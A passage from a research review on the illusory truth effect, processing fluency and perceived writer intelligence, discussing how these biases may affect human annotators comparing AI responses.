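In an invented example with K = 0.8, F = 0.1 and G = 0.5, people accept a new falsehood 10% of the time. Once it is repeated, they accept it 11% of the time if knowledge comes first and 19% if repetition comes first. Knowing a subject well would therefore protect an annotator almost completely from the effect of repetition only if knowledge comes first.

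Schmidt and Heck's results fit the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as it would if people relied on repetition before knowledge. However, Schmidt and Heck could not rule out that people rely on knowledge first, provided that people know more about the true statements than about the false ones. When they reanalysed Fazio and colleagues' data, the knowledge-first account with this assumption also fitted well.

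Firm opinions do not seem to prevent the effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, which analysed data from 47 and 110 people who accepted climate science. Seeing a sceptical claim once before raised their average rating on a six-point scale by 0.48 points in the smaller experiment and 0.63 in the larger. In the larger experiment, this took the average from 3.02 to 3.65, just past the midpoint. That experiment used only four sceptical claims, so the exact size of the effect may depend on the choice of claims.

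### Very implausible claims

Researchers have had mixed results with extremely implausible claims. Hassan and Barber cite work in which repetition raised belief even in the claim that the earth is a perfect square, while Ye and colleagues note that other studies found no reliable effect for such claims. Small changes in belief may not show up on a rating scale, because someone whose confidence that a claim is false drops from 99.9% to 99% will still choose "definitely false".

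Differences in plausibility can also make repetition seem to work better for some topics than others. In a study by Béna and colleagues, the effect was about four times as large for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but people had found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with 296 Americans and matched the two kinds of claim for plausibility. Repetition raised ratings on a six-point scale from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for false trivia. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though in a more detailed analysis the effect was slightly larger for trivia.

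Both increases are much smaller than the 0.68 points in Henderson, Simons and Barr's immediate test, even though Bowes and Fazio also tested people immediately. Bowes and Fazio used mostly implausible claims, while Henderson, Simons and Barr chose claims near the middle of the scale. The usual figures for trivia are therefore close to the best case for the effect.

### Ease of processing or links in memory

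The usual explanation is that repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. This is often a reasonable guess, because people have learned that ease and truth tend to go together, but not when the ease comes only from having seen the claim in an experiment. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the effect can reverse when people have learned to associate ease with falsehood, which would be hard to explain if ease played no part.

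In 2017, Unkelbach and Rom proposed a different explanation, the referential account. On this account, a statement brings to mind the things it refers to, and people judge it true if their memory links those things coherently. Most people have no link between capybaras and marsupials. Reading that the capybara is the largest marsupial creates one, so the claim fits their memory better the next time they see it.

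The two accounts are compatible, since a claim that fits well with memory may also be easier to process. Both can explain why the effect survives rewording and why it fades. They make different predictions about contradictory claims, as when someone who has read that the capybara is a marsupial later reads that it is a rodent. If only ease of processing mattered, the second claim should seem truer, or at least no less true, because the first made capybaras easier to think about. The referential account predicts that the second claim should seem less true, because it conflicts with the new link between capybaras and marsupials.

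Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, review three earlier experiments in which people rated statements that contradicted claims they had already read as less true than new claims. In one of them, by Unkelbach and Rom, people also responded faster to the contradictions than to new claims. This suggests the contradictions were easier to process, so difficulty cannot explain the lower ratings. But Unkelbach and Rom had not warned people that the statements might be false, so participants may have believed what they read and reasoned from it.

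Mikell and Powell therefore told people that some statements were false, and they tested less direct implications. One false statement was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it continued during both world wars. Another was that no US astronaut had died since the Challenger disaster of 1986. To notice that this contradicts the true claim that the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, a reader has to work out that astronauts were on board and would have died.

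In three experiments, people who had read false statements rated claims implied by those statements as truer, and claims that contradicted them as less true. In the first experiment, people had already judged whether the original statements were true, so they may have wanted their later ratings to be consistent with those judgments. In the second, they had only rated how interesting the statements were, and the effect was somewhat larger.

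The effects were small. When Mikell and Powell reduced the ratings to "true" or "false", an earlier statement that implied a claim would have raised the claim's chance of being rated "true" from 50% to about 57% in each of the first two experiments and 53% in the third. In that analysis, the third result was consistent with no effect, although the main analysis ruled that out.

These results are evidence against the idea that ease of processing is the whole explanation, but they do not establish the referential account. Mikell and Powell prefer a simpler explanation, in which people partly believe what they read, even after a warning, and then draw conclusions from it. They accept that fluency contributes to the ordinary illusory truth effect.

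The average of 0.37 measures the effect of repetition, which makes a claim easier to process but also changes what people remember and perhaps what they believe. For Premise 2, it therefore can't be used as an estimate of how much ease of reading raises perceived truth. A direct test has to make a claim easier or harder to read without repeating it, for example by changing the print contrast, and such experiments have had mixed results.

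### Familiar claims and conventional wording

The illusory truth effect concerns claims that people have met before, not conventional prose. Both answers about stale bread say that starch forms crystals again and makes the loaf firm. An annotator who has read this elsewhere may find both answers more believable, because a repeated claim can seem truer even when it is reworded. Ye and colleagues found no sign that exact repetition works better than rewording, so the answer with the more usual wording would not clearly have an advantage. To test whether conventional prose makes claims seem truer, a researcher would have to present claims that are new to readers in both conventional and unusual wording.

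The effect is more likely to influence an annotator's choice when two responses make different claims. If one repeats a popular misconception and the other corrects it, the annotator has probably seen the misconception more often. But this would lead the annotator to prefer common claims, not necessarily familiar wording, because a response can state a common misconception in very unusual prose.

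## Why ease of processing is taken for quality

Repetition is only one way to make something easier to process. If ease itself makes things more likeable and claims more believable, other ways of producing it should have the same effects. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* reports that people found a picture prettier when a matching image came just before it than when a mismatched one did. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which people found aphorisms truer when they rhymed, giving the example of "Birds of a feather flock together" compared with "flock conjointly". The rhyming version of that proverb is also the familiar one, so rhyme may not explain the whole difference.

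Psychologists disagree about why ease has these effects. Some think ease is pleasant, some that people mistake its cause, and some that people have learned what it usually indicates. This matters for annotation because annotators who know why a response is easy to process would still favour it under some of these explanations but not others.

### Ease as a pleasant feeling

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argue that easy processing feels good because it may indicate that the mind is recognising something without errors, or that the thing is familiar and therefore unlikely to be harmful. People then treat this slight pleasure as their reaction to the thing itself, and judge the thing more favourably.

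Reber and colleagues describe the experiment most relevant to reading, by Winkielman and Fazendeiro. People saw a word before each picture and then rated the picture. They liked a picture most after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk). The words changed conceptual fluency, as the wording does in the bread example.

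Winkielman and Fazendeiro then repeated the experiment with strange background music. They told some people that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and others that it might affect how they felt about the pictures. People who could blame the music for the ease still preferred pictures that followed related words, but people who could blame it for their feelings did not. Reber and colleagues conclude that people had judged the pictures by the feeling that ease produced rather than by the ease itself. However, telling people that music may change their feelings about a picture comes close to telling them not to trust their ratings, which might have weakened any preference.

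Researchers can detect feelings without asking about them by recording the activity of facial muscles. Winkielman and Cacioppo found that pictures that were easier to process increased activity in the muscle people use to smile. The difference appeared within three seconds, before people gave their ratings, and there was no such change in the muscle used to frown.

Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, found a different pattern with statements. They had 75 students sort trivia statements by topic. The students then judged the truth of a mix of old and new statements ten minutes later, and of a different mix a week later. At ten minutes, the frowning muscle was less active for old statements than for new ones. The smiling muscle was no more active for old statements, and if anything slightly less. The odds of a student calling a statement true were 2.5 times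 as high for old statements as for new ones.

A relaxed frown muscle is weak evidence of pleasure, because people also frown when they concentrate. The muscle recordings also explained very little of repetition's effect on truth judgments. When Stump and colleagues included them in their statistical model, the estimated effect fell by less than 3%, from 0.924 to 0.899. Muscle activity is a noisy measure, so feelings may account for more than that. But after a week, repetition no longer detectably affected the muscles, while the odds of a "true" judgment were still 1.4 times as high for old statements as for new ones. The effect on perceived truth therefore doesn't seem to depend on this facial reaction.

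Experiments that manipulate feelings have also had mixed results. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, the illusory truth effect was smaller when people had an irrelevant explanation for any change in how they felt, which supports the pleasure account. But *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* reports four experiments that put people in good or bad moods before or after they saw the items. The moods changed as intended, but the mere exposure effect stayed the same. These experiments don't rule out the small feeling that one item produces, because a general mood may not interact with it.

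*The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* (Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman, 2020) reports a result that is harder for the pleasure account to explain. Students saw two families of dot patterns, each made by moving the dots of a standard pattern that they did not see at first. Patterns from one family always appeared next to pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and those from the other next to unpleasant ones, such as dental treatment. Typical patterns are easier to classify, so if ease is pleasant, students should have liked the standard best in both families.

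In the pleasant family, participants rated the standard higher than other new patterns, at 6.30 compared with 6.00 on a nine-point scale. In the unpleasant family, they rated it lower, at 4.01 compared with 4.20. A second experiment, which never mentioned that there were two families, produced the same result with somewhat larger differences. Vogel and colleagues suggest that the most typical member of a category brings to mind the whole category and what people think of it. They allow that ease may still be slightly pleasant, but in the unpleasant family that pleasure was too weak to make up for the associations.

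Annotators who associate conventional prose with reliable reference books may favour the most typical example of it. But if they have come to associate a chatbot's usual style with empty answers, they may like the most typical example of that style least, even though it is very easy to read.

### Mistaking the cause of ease

Schwarz (2023) points out that ease can affect judgments of both beauty and truth even when it comes only from incidental influences. The psychologists Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino explain this with a misattribution model, which does not assume that ease is pleasant. In their model, earlier contact makes an item easier to process, and people notice that it stands out and look for a reason. They like the item more if they decide the reason is its quality, but not if they realise they have seen it before.

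Reber and Unkelbach describe a similar experiment on truth by Begg and colleagues. People heard some statements in a male voice and others in a female voice, and were told that everything one voice said was false. They later judged those false statements true more often than statements they had never heard. Apparently they had forgotten which voice each statement came from, but still found the statement easier to process.

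Bornstein and D'Agostino tested their model in 1994 by changing what people believed about the items (Chenier, 2010, *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, gives a detailed account). In one experiment, people saw items for long enough to notice them, then rated a mixture of old and new ones. Some were told that every item was old, some that every item was new, and some nothing. Those told that everything was new preferred the old items most, those told nothing preferred them less strongly, and those told that everything was old showed no preference. Ratings of the new items hardly differed between the groups, so people seemed to have rated old items lower when they had another explanation for why those items were easy to process.

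Lee ran a very similar experiment in the same year and got a different result. People who believed they had seen all the patterns before liked the old ones just as much as other people did, and liked the new ones slightly more. Lee thought that believing something is familiar reduces uncertainty and so makes it more likeable. Chenier tried to settle the matter with a less obvious method. He varied whether most of the items people rated were old or new, instead of telling them what to believe. His results agreed with Lee's.

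The two 1994 experiments differ in which ratings changed, but in both, the gap between old and new items was smaller when people thought they had seen every item before. An annotator's choice between two responses depends on that gap, so either result would mean a weaker preference for the familiar one. The difference still matters for theory, because only Bornstein and D'Agostino's result shows people giving lower ratings to the items that were actually easier to process.

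### Discounting and overcorrection

Discounting means giving a feeling less weight after noticing that its cause is irrelevant. Reber and Unkelbach give the example that people often assume a city they recognise is larger than one they don't, but rely on this rule less when they know another reason for recognising the name. Most people have heard of Chernobyl because of its nuclear accident, so they do not conclude that it is a large city.

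People can discount ease of processing more easily when its cause is obvious. Reber and colleagues cite an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana in which liking rose over the first nine showings of an item. After 27 showings, liking had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice, but fallen if it was obvious. Boredom could also explain the fall, since people may tire sooner of repetition they have noticed.

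To correct a judgment accurately, a person has to do several things. They must notice that something irrelevant may have influenced them, work out which item it favoured, and estimate by how much. Suppose that two answers both deserve 5 points out of 7, and that ease adds 0.3 to an annotator's rating of the conventional one. If the annotator subtracts c points from that rating to correct for ease, its remaining advantage is:

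advantage = 0.3 − c

If c is 0.1, the conventional answer still leads by 0.2 points. If c is 0.5, it trails by 0.2, because the annotator has overcorrected and is now biased against easy text. The annotator can't tell from reading the answers that 0.3 is the right number. If they subtract 0.5 from both answers to be safe, both ratings are too low and the conventional answer still leads by 0.3.

Bornstein and D'Agostino's other 1994 experiment may show this last kind of correction. They flashed items too briefly for people to notice them, then told some people that all the items they were about to rate were old. These people gave lower ratings to both old and new items. Earlier exposure had not made the new items easier to process, so if people were correcting for it, they corrected too much. But as Chenier points out, people may instead have expected old items to be boring. Bornstein and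 D'Agostino accepted that people might have been doing what they thought the experiment called for, and considered their experiment with visible items stronger evidence.

People can also overcorrect for difficulty. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, readers who could blame faint print on low toner rated the writer as more intelligent than readers of a clear copy did.

### Learning what ease means

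Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people use ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two usually go together. If so, people with different experience should learn to interpret ease differently. Reber and Unkelbach describe how he tested this. People first saw statements they knew to be true (a day has 24 hours) or false (aluminium is heavier than gold). Some were easy to read because their colour contrasted strongly with the background, while others had weak contrast.

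In the training phase, one group saw all the true statements in strong contrast, which made them easy to read, and all the false ones in weak contrast, which made them hard to read. Another group saw the reverse. Everyone then judged new statements, again in strong or weak contrast, that few people would know to be true or false, such as one on how cactuses reproduce. The first group called the easy statements true more often, which is the usual result, while the second group called the hard ones true more often.

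The reversal is hard to explain if people simply like what is easy and believe what they like. It also suggests that people can stop trusting ease without discovering its cause. But the reversal may not have changed what ease meant to them outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach compare it to murder mysteries, where experienced readers learn that the obvious suspect is never guilty but don't apply this rule to the rest of life. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, people who had learned from colour contrast that ease meant falsehood also applied this to statements that were easy because they had been repeated. Other researchers did not find this transfer in later experiments, so people may learn separate lessons about different kinds of ease.

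*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the learning account. It reports that repeated information seemed both truer and more fake, whereas it should have seemed truer and less fake if repetition worked by making information feel good. The paper concludes that people's judgments reflect what they have learned about repeated information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, however, stronger contrast made pictures seem prettier and less ugly, as the pleasure account predicts. Pleasure may therefore matter more for judgments of appearance, and learning more for judgments of truth, which are usually closer to the judgments annotators make.

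People can also learn what ease means from what others tell them. Winkielman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. After the harder task, people judged their childhood less happy if they had been told that a childhood is hard to remember when something bad happened in it, and happier if they had been told that it is hard to remember when nothing bad happened. A reader might similarly take easy prose as a sign that the writer is skilled or simple-minded, depending on what they have been told.

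Winkielman and colleagues argue that what ease means to people also depends on their expectations and goals. A traveller looking for the right platform wants a clear answer at once, while a novel reader may be disappointed to guess the ending early. Annotators might therefore value ease in an answer about train times but rate a poem lower for it.

Some initial difficulty may even add to the pleasure of understanding. Chenier gave people a passage with much of the information missing, then the full version. They liked the full version more when the first one was less complete. Readers could similarly like an unusual explanation more because it takes a moment to understand, provided they do understand it.

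### A reader who knows why a response is easy

Suppose an annotator has read ten responses this morning that each restated the question, answered it in three short paragraphs and ended with an offer of further help. The next pair contains an eleventh response of this kind and an equally good one with a different structure. The annotator finds the eleventh easier to read, and knows this is only because they have read ten others like it.

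On the pleasure account, the annotator will probably still prefer the familiar text, because the ease feels good even when its source is known. In the experiment with background music, people kept their preference when they could explain the ease and lost it only when they could explain their feelings. To lose the preference, the annotator would have to realise that the pleasant feeling itself came from practice.

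The misattribution model predicts that the preference for a familiar response will disappear once the annotator has correctly identified why it is easy to process. If the annotator overcorrects, they will prefer the other response.

If people learn what ease means, the annotator's interpretation of it depends on the ten earlier responses. If most of them were good, the annotator may treat the familiar format as a good sign, and if most contained errors, as a warning. Without feedback, the annotator would have to rely on a lifetime of experience in which easy text was usually sound. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes processing easier, but that people do not automatically interpret or use that ease. The annotator would therefore still find the response easy, but could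 decide that the ease means nothing.

The existing evidence does not clearly favour one of these predictions. Kirby's experiments with rehearsed letters are hard to explain with the misattribution model. The reversal experiments support the learning account, but they tested judgements of truth, and annotators also judge style and usefulness. Researchers could test the predictions directly by having annotators read ten responses in one format before choosing between that format and another. They could tell one group that practice makes a format easier to read, tell a second group that practice makes people like it, and give a third group feedback showing that responses in the practised format were often wrong. If only the second group stopped preferring the practised format, that would support the pleasure account.

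### When ease is good evidence

Ease of processing can be useful evidence of quality. Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons why claims that are easy to process should tend to be true. The Great Pyramid has only one true height and countless false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one, unless a specific error has become common. People also usually say what they believe, and most of what they say about simple facts is right.

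For prose, the most important reason ease is taken for quality is that coherent text is easier to process. True statements have to be consistent with one another, so a text that contradicts itself must contain at least one error. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people found groups of three words easier to process when the words were related in meaning, even if they did not notice the relationship. Readers may therefore find a text with a gap or contradiction difficult before they can say what is wrong with it. A muddled explanation is often hard to read because the writer did not understand the subject.

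Reber and Unkelbach also make a formal argument, based on Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They consider only claims that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false claims equally easy to process. An easy claim is then as likely to be true as any other claim the person has met, so if 90% of those are true, 90% of the easy ones are too. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, students accepted about 60% of repeated statements. Someone who did this in a world where 90% were true would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than guessing.

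This shows that believing claims that are easy to process can be a reasonable habit, but not that ease helps people tell true claims from false ones. Under Reber and Unkelbach's assumption, ease does not help at all with claims a person has met before, because the false ones are just as easy to process.

One of their reviewers calculated an example of the opposite situation. Suppose that one in 1,000 possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements are easy to process, compared with one in 1,000 false ones. Ease then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to 25%, so it is very informative even though three quarters of the easy statements are false.

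Annotators have to decide which of two responses is better, so they need ease to be informative in this second way. Suppose the easier response is better in 60% of pairs. Ease should then multiply the odds in favour of the easier response by 60/40, or 1.5. Now suppose an annotator has checked the facts and is 80% sure that the harder response is better, which is odds of 4 to 1. If ease is independent of what the annotator checked, it should reduce these odds to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, so the annotator should still choose the harder response.

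Annotators make an error when they give ease more weight than this. When ease comes only from the annotator's own reading history, it is equally likely for good and bad responses, so the correct multiplier is 1. The multiplier also falls to 1 once the annotator has checked everything that ease might have indicated. In the stale bread example, the annotator already knows that both answers are correct, so ease is no further evidence of accuracy.

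How much weight readers should give to ease of reading also depends on who wrote the text. People learn what ease indicates about a text largely from human writing, where confused authors often write confusing prose. A language model can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one, so annotators who rely on ease as much as they would with a human author may give it too much weight.

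## Plain wording and the perceived intelligence of the writer

Readers also judge a writer by how easy the text is to process. This matters for Premise 2, because an annotator who thinks a response comes from a competent source will probably rate it higher. The best-known evidence comes from five experiments with Stanford undergraduates in Oppenheimer's (2006) *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. Oppenheimer also polled 110 students, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments tested whether complicated language has that effect on readers.

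### Five experiments at Stanford

In the first experiment, 71 students each read one excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Oppenheimer counted confidence in a rejection as negative, so scores could range from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the partly lengthened versions and −2.1 for the fully lengthened ones.

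However, replacing words with longer ones also made the essays worse. One applicant's hope to "learn to know literature well" became a hope to "learn to recognize literature satisfactorily". A student who turned this applicant down may have objected to the misused words rather than the effort of reading them.

In the second experiment, Oppenheimer therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. He gave each of 39 students one of the translations and told half of them who the author was. Students who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, by 0.9 points on a 7-point scale when they knew it was Descartes and by 0.7 when they did not. Knowing the author's name made about twice as much difference to the ratings as the choice of translation did.

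The harder translation in this experiment has contorted sentences and begins "There remain to be investigated by me many things". Its words are shorter on average than those in the easier translation (4.3 letters compared with 4.6), so the experiment did not really test the effect of long words. Readers may have blamed the author for a clumsy translation.

The third experiment reversed the procedure of the first. Oppenheimer took two paragraphs from the abstract of a sociology dissertation and replaced words of nine letters or more with short synonyms. The 85 students rated the writer of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 compared with 4.26 for the original. This suggests that mechanical substitution did not cause the low ratings in the first experiment, since it should then have lowered them here too.

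This experiment is also the most informative about typical text. The simplified version replaced "institutional development" with "societal advance", to which a base model would almost certainly assign a lower probability in a sociology abstract. Students still thought more highly of the simplified version's writer. Similarly, the unusual answer about stale bread has fewer syllables than the conventional one, so a preference for short words would favour the unusual answer.

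The last two experiments changed only how the text looked. In the fourth, 51 students read the best of the admission essays in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font. The instructions were in the same font as the essay, so students would not think the applicant had chosen it. In the fifth, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or with low toner, which left the text faint and streaked. The decorative font lowered the writer's perceived intelligence, but the low toner raised it. Students with the faint copy were also more willing to admit the applicant (2.0 on the scale from −7 to 7, compared with −1.8 for the normal copy).

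The table gives the main results, with two-sided p-values recalculated from the published test statistics. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

| What changed | Students | Rating | Easier version | Harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long words added to admission essays | 71 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
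| Translation of Descartes, author named | 39 in both rows | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 for both rows |
| Translation of Descartes, author not named | | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Long words removed from a dissertation abstract | 85 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| Font | 51 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| Toner | 27 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

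### How strong is the evidence?

Oppenheimer reports all of these differences as significant at the 5% level, but the first four do not clearly reach it on the usual two-sided test. For the admission essays he gives F(2, 70) = 2.46, where F compares the variation between the three groups with the variation within them. With three groups, the p-value has a simple formula:

p = (1 + 2F/70)^(−70/2) = (1 + 4.92/70)^(−35) ≈ 0.093

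F would have had to be at least 3.13 to be significant. The results for the translations, F(1, 39) = 3.65, and for the font, t(49) = 1.69, are also not significant. The result for the dissertation abstract, t(83) = 1.988, has a p-value of 0.0501.

Oppenheimer says that his test of the font was one-sided. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, and the results for the translations and the abstract would also be significant if tested this way. But a one-sided test is appropriate only if the researcher would have treated the opposite result as no result. In his introduction, Oppenheimer calls both views of long words plausible, and a finding that long words make writers seem clever would have been just as interesting.

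The sample for the dissertation abstract raises another doubt. Thirty-five students took part in laboratory sessions, and Oppenheimer recruited another 50 outside dining halls, but he does not explain why. If he decided to recruit more after testing the first 35 for significance, the risk of a false positive would have been between 8% and 9% instead of 5%.

The finding may still be true, because all three experiments on wording had results in the same direction. The first found a significant correlation of −0.24 between the amount of lengthening and the admission score (two-sided p ≈ 0.04). Testing this correlation suits the hypothesis better than a general comparison of three groups. Combining this result with those of the next two experiments gives a p-value of about 0.001, if Oppenheimer ran no similar experiments that failed. The effect's size is much less certain. For the dissertation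 abstract, d is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.87, and that experiment used only one text.

Evidence that ease of processing caused the difference is weaker still. In the first experiment, the correlation shrank from −0.24 to −0.14 when Oppenheimer controlled for how hard students had found the excerpt. We would expect this if difficulty lowered the scores, but also if students who thought an essay was badly written called it hard to understand. The corresponding tests in the second and third experiments were not significant.

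The low-toner result has the smallest p-value but is the hardest to believe at face value. Oppenheimer explains it as overcorrection, but the effect in favour of the faint copy (d = 1.09) was more than twice the font effect (d = 0.48) that such a correction is supposed to cancel. With 27 students, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. He also mentions unpublished work in which people under time pressure needed a much more obvious cause before they discounted difficulty, while highly motivated people needed a less obvious one.

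Popular accounts make stronger claims, such as the subtitle of Quillette's *Stupid Is as Stupid Writes* (2018), "Even geniuses sound unintelligent when they use big words." However, in the only experiment that involved a recognised genius, students who knew they were reading Descartes rated his intelligence at 5.6 out of 7 even in the harder translation.

### Later tests

Oppenheimer's paper seems to have no well-known direct replication. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts, *Has this study been replicated?*, which covers more than 4,400 findings. The atlas's page for *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, the journal that published the paper, lists 11 findings, none of them his. The atlas is incomplete, so somebody may have attempted a replication.

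The closest large test found the opposite for intelligence. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) compared summaries that scientists had written of their papers for the general public with short summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the papers' abstracts. In one experiment, 274 Americans each read three summaries and rated the scientist who had supposedly written each one. They found GPT-4's summaries much clearer, by about 1.5 points out of 7, but rated the scientists credited with them as slightly less intelligent (5.00 compared with 5.15). A second experiment, with 250 people and 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, found almost the same difference (5.07 compared with 5.24).

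Both differences are small, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.13 or 0.14. The simpler summaries did better on other traits. In the first experiment, people rated their writers as more credible (4.72 compared with 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 compared with 4.42). In the second, these differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Ease of reading may therefore raise some ratings of a writer and lower others, which an average across traits would hide.

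Markowitz changed more than the wording. GPT-4 worked only from the abstracts and may have left out technical details that made the scientists seem intelligent. Oppenheimer's synonyms kept the content closer to the original, but he tested one academic text on 85 students. The newer experiments are better evidence for science writing, and in them plain wording did not reliably make the writer seem more intelligent.

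### Clicks on simple headlines

News sites have produced far larger tests of wording. They often randomly assign visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, scored such headlines for simplicity using word commonness, formality, a readability formula and character count. They then took the simplest and most complex headlines from each test and checked whether larger gaps in simplicity went with larger gaps in clicks.

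Simpler headlines drew slightly more clicks. The correlation between differences in simplicity and differences in click rate was 0.055 in about 7,200 tests at *The Washington Post* and 0.022 in 22,664 tests at *Upworthy*, a site for uplifting stories. Simplicity accounted for about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation in those click-rate differences. Shulman and colleagues point out that small effects matter to a newspaper with 70 million visitors a month. If each visitor reads three stories, raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% brings more than 200,000 extra readers.

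The *Upworthy* result also depends on the method. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive, using a plan that other researchers had reviewed before most of the data became available. They had predicted that more readable headlines would do worse, but found no significant effect. Their estimate implies that the more readable of two otherwise similar headlines wins 50.5% of the time, and the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 51.1%. Longer headlines won 51.8% of the time. They measured readability only with a formula based on sentence length and syllables, while Shulman and colleagues' index also included common words and informal style, which may matter more.

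Simple wording had a much larger effect in a controlled experiment. Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people ten headlines. The wording of some headlines was simple or complex depending on the group, and the rest served as a comparison. About 69% of people picked one of the varied headlines when the wording was simple, compared with 44% when it was complex. People also recognised phrases from the simple headlines better afterwards (d = 0.55), which suggests they had read them more closely.

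The researchers then gave the same task to 249 professional writers, many of them current or former journalists, and headline simplicity had no detectable effect on what they chose or remembered. They remembered the headlines better overall than the general public did. Shulman and colleagues suggest that journalists read more thoroughly, though these participants had signed up for a webinar on effective writing and may have tried harder. The writers did no better than chance at guessing which headlines had won the *Post*'s tests.

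A click shows that a headline attracted attention, not that the reader thought it was well written. Visitors to a news site can skip headlines that look difficult, but annotators have to read both responses, so simple wording mostly loses this advantage. Annotators who read closely may be more like the journalists than the visitors.

Plain language also has practical benefits in official documents. Shulman and colleagues cite field experiments in which simpler documents and application procedures led more people to appear in court, sign up for insurance or submit government forms. Better understanding alone could explain these benefits, even if people's opinion of the writer didn't change.

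### Why graders reward rare words

Essay grades provide some evidence against the idea that plain wording makes writers seem more intelligent. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) used software to compare essays that experts had scored high with essays they had scored low. The high-scoring essays contained rarer words, and syntax and variety of vocabulary also helped to tell the two groups apart. Oppenheimer himself cites research in which students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades.

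These findings are compatible with Oppenheimer's experiments, because the grading studies compare different writers, while he compared versions of the same text. People who know more words often have more to say. A student with a large vocabulary may write "ambivalent" because it is the exact word, while a student with a thesaurus may use it to mean "undecided", which is slightly wrong. Rare words could therefore be more common in better essays, even though adding them to any particular essay makes it worse. Oppenheimer limits his conclusion to needless complexity and accepts that a long word may help when it is the best one available.

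An annotator's preference for plain or elaborate wording is not necessarily a bias. For example, a response that uses the correct technical term may come from a model that handles the subject better. But preferring technical terms is a mistake when they add nothing to the meaning.

The reader's expertise also changes which words are easy. A cardiologist reads "myocardial infarction" as quickly as "heart attack", and may wonder about a colleague who avoids it. Oppenheimer notes that experts find their own jargon much easier than outsiders do, and that a lack of jargon can suggest the writer is from outside the field. But experts don't always like the jargon they know, and Shulman and colleagues cite research in which lawyers disliked legalese just as other people did. Less skilled readers might also have reacted differently from Oppenheimer's students, who were well educated and could work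 out the difficult passages.

Readers also expect different things from different genres. Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson tested this in three studies, and their abstract appears in the kitchen table math blog post *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013). They made texts harder to process by changing the font or the reader's facial expression. People judged the difficult texts to be better when they thought the source aimed to inform rather than entertain. This fits the idea that readers forgive difficulty where they expect it, but it doesn't show that difficult informative texts seemed better than easy ones, because the comparison is between two kinds of source.

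Oppenheimer's results may differ from Markowitz's because readers distinguish difficult ideas from difficult words. Someone who reads a simplified summary may conclude that the research was simple, but someone who reads "satisfactorily" in place of "well" has no reason to credit the writer with deeper thought. This explanation is more likely than genre alone, which cannot account for the difference because a dissertation abstract and a summary of a scientific paper are both academic writing. To test it, a researcher would have to vary the technical content and the wording separately.

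### Judging the writers of AI prose

AI assistance can greatly improve readers' impressions of a writer. In experiments reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. One of three AI models from 2024 or 2025 then wrote each person a paragraph on the same issue, which they could edit. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than the unassisted ones, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. The odds of a reader placing the writer in a higher educational category were 5.3 times as high with AI assistance.

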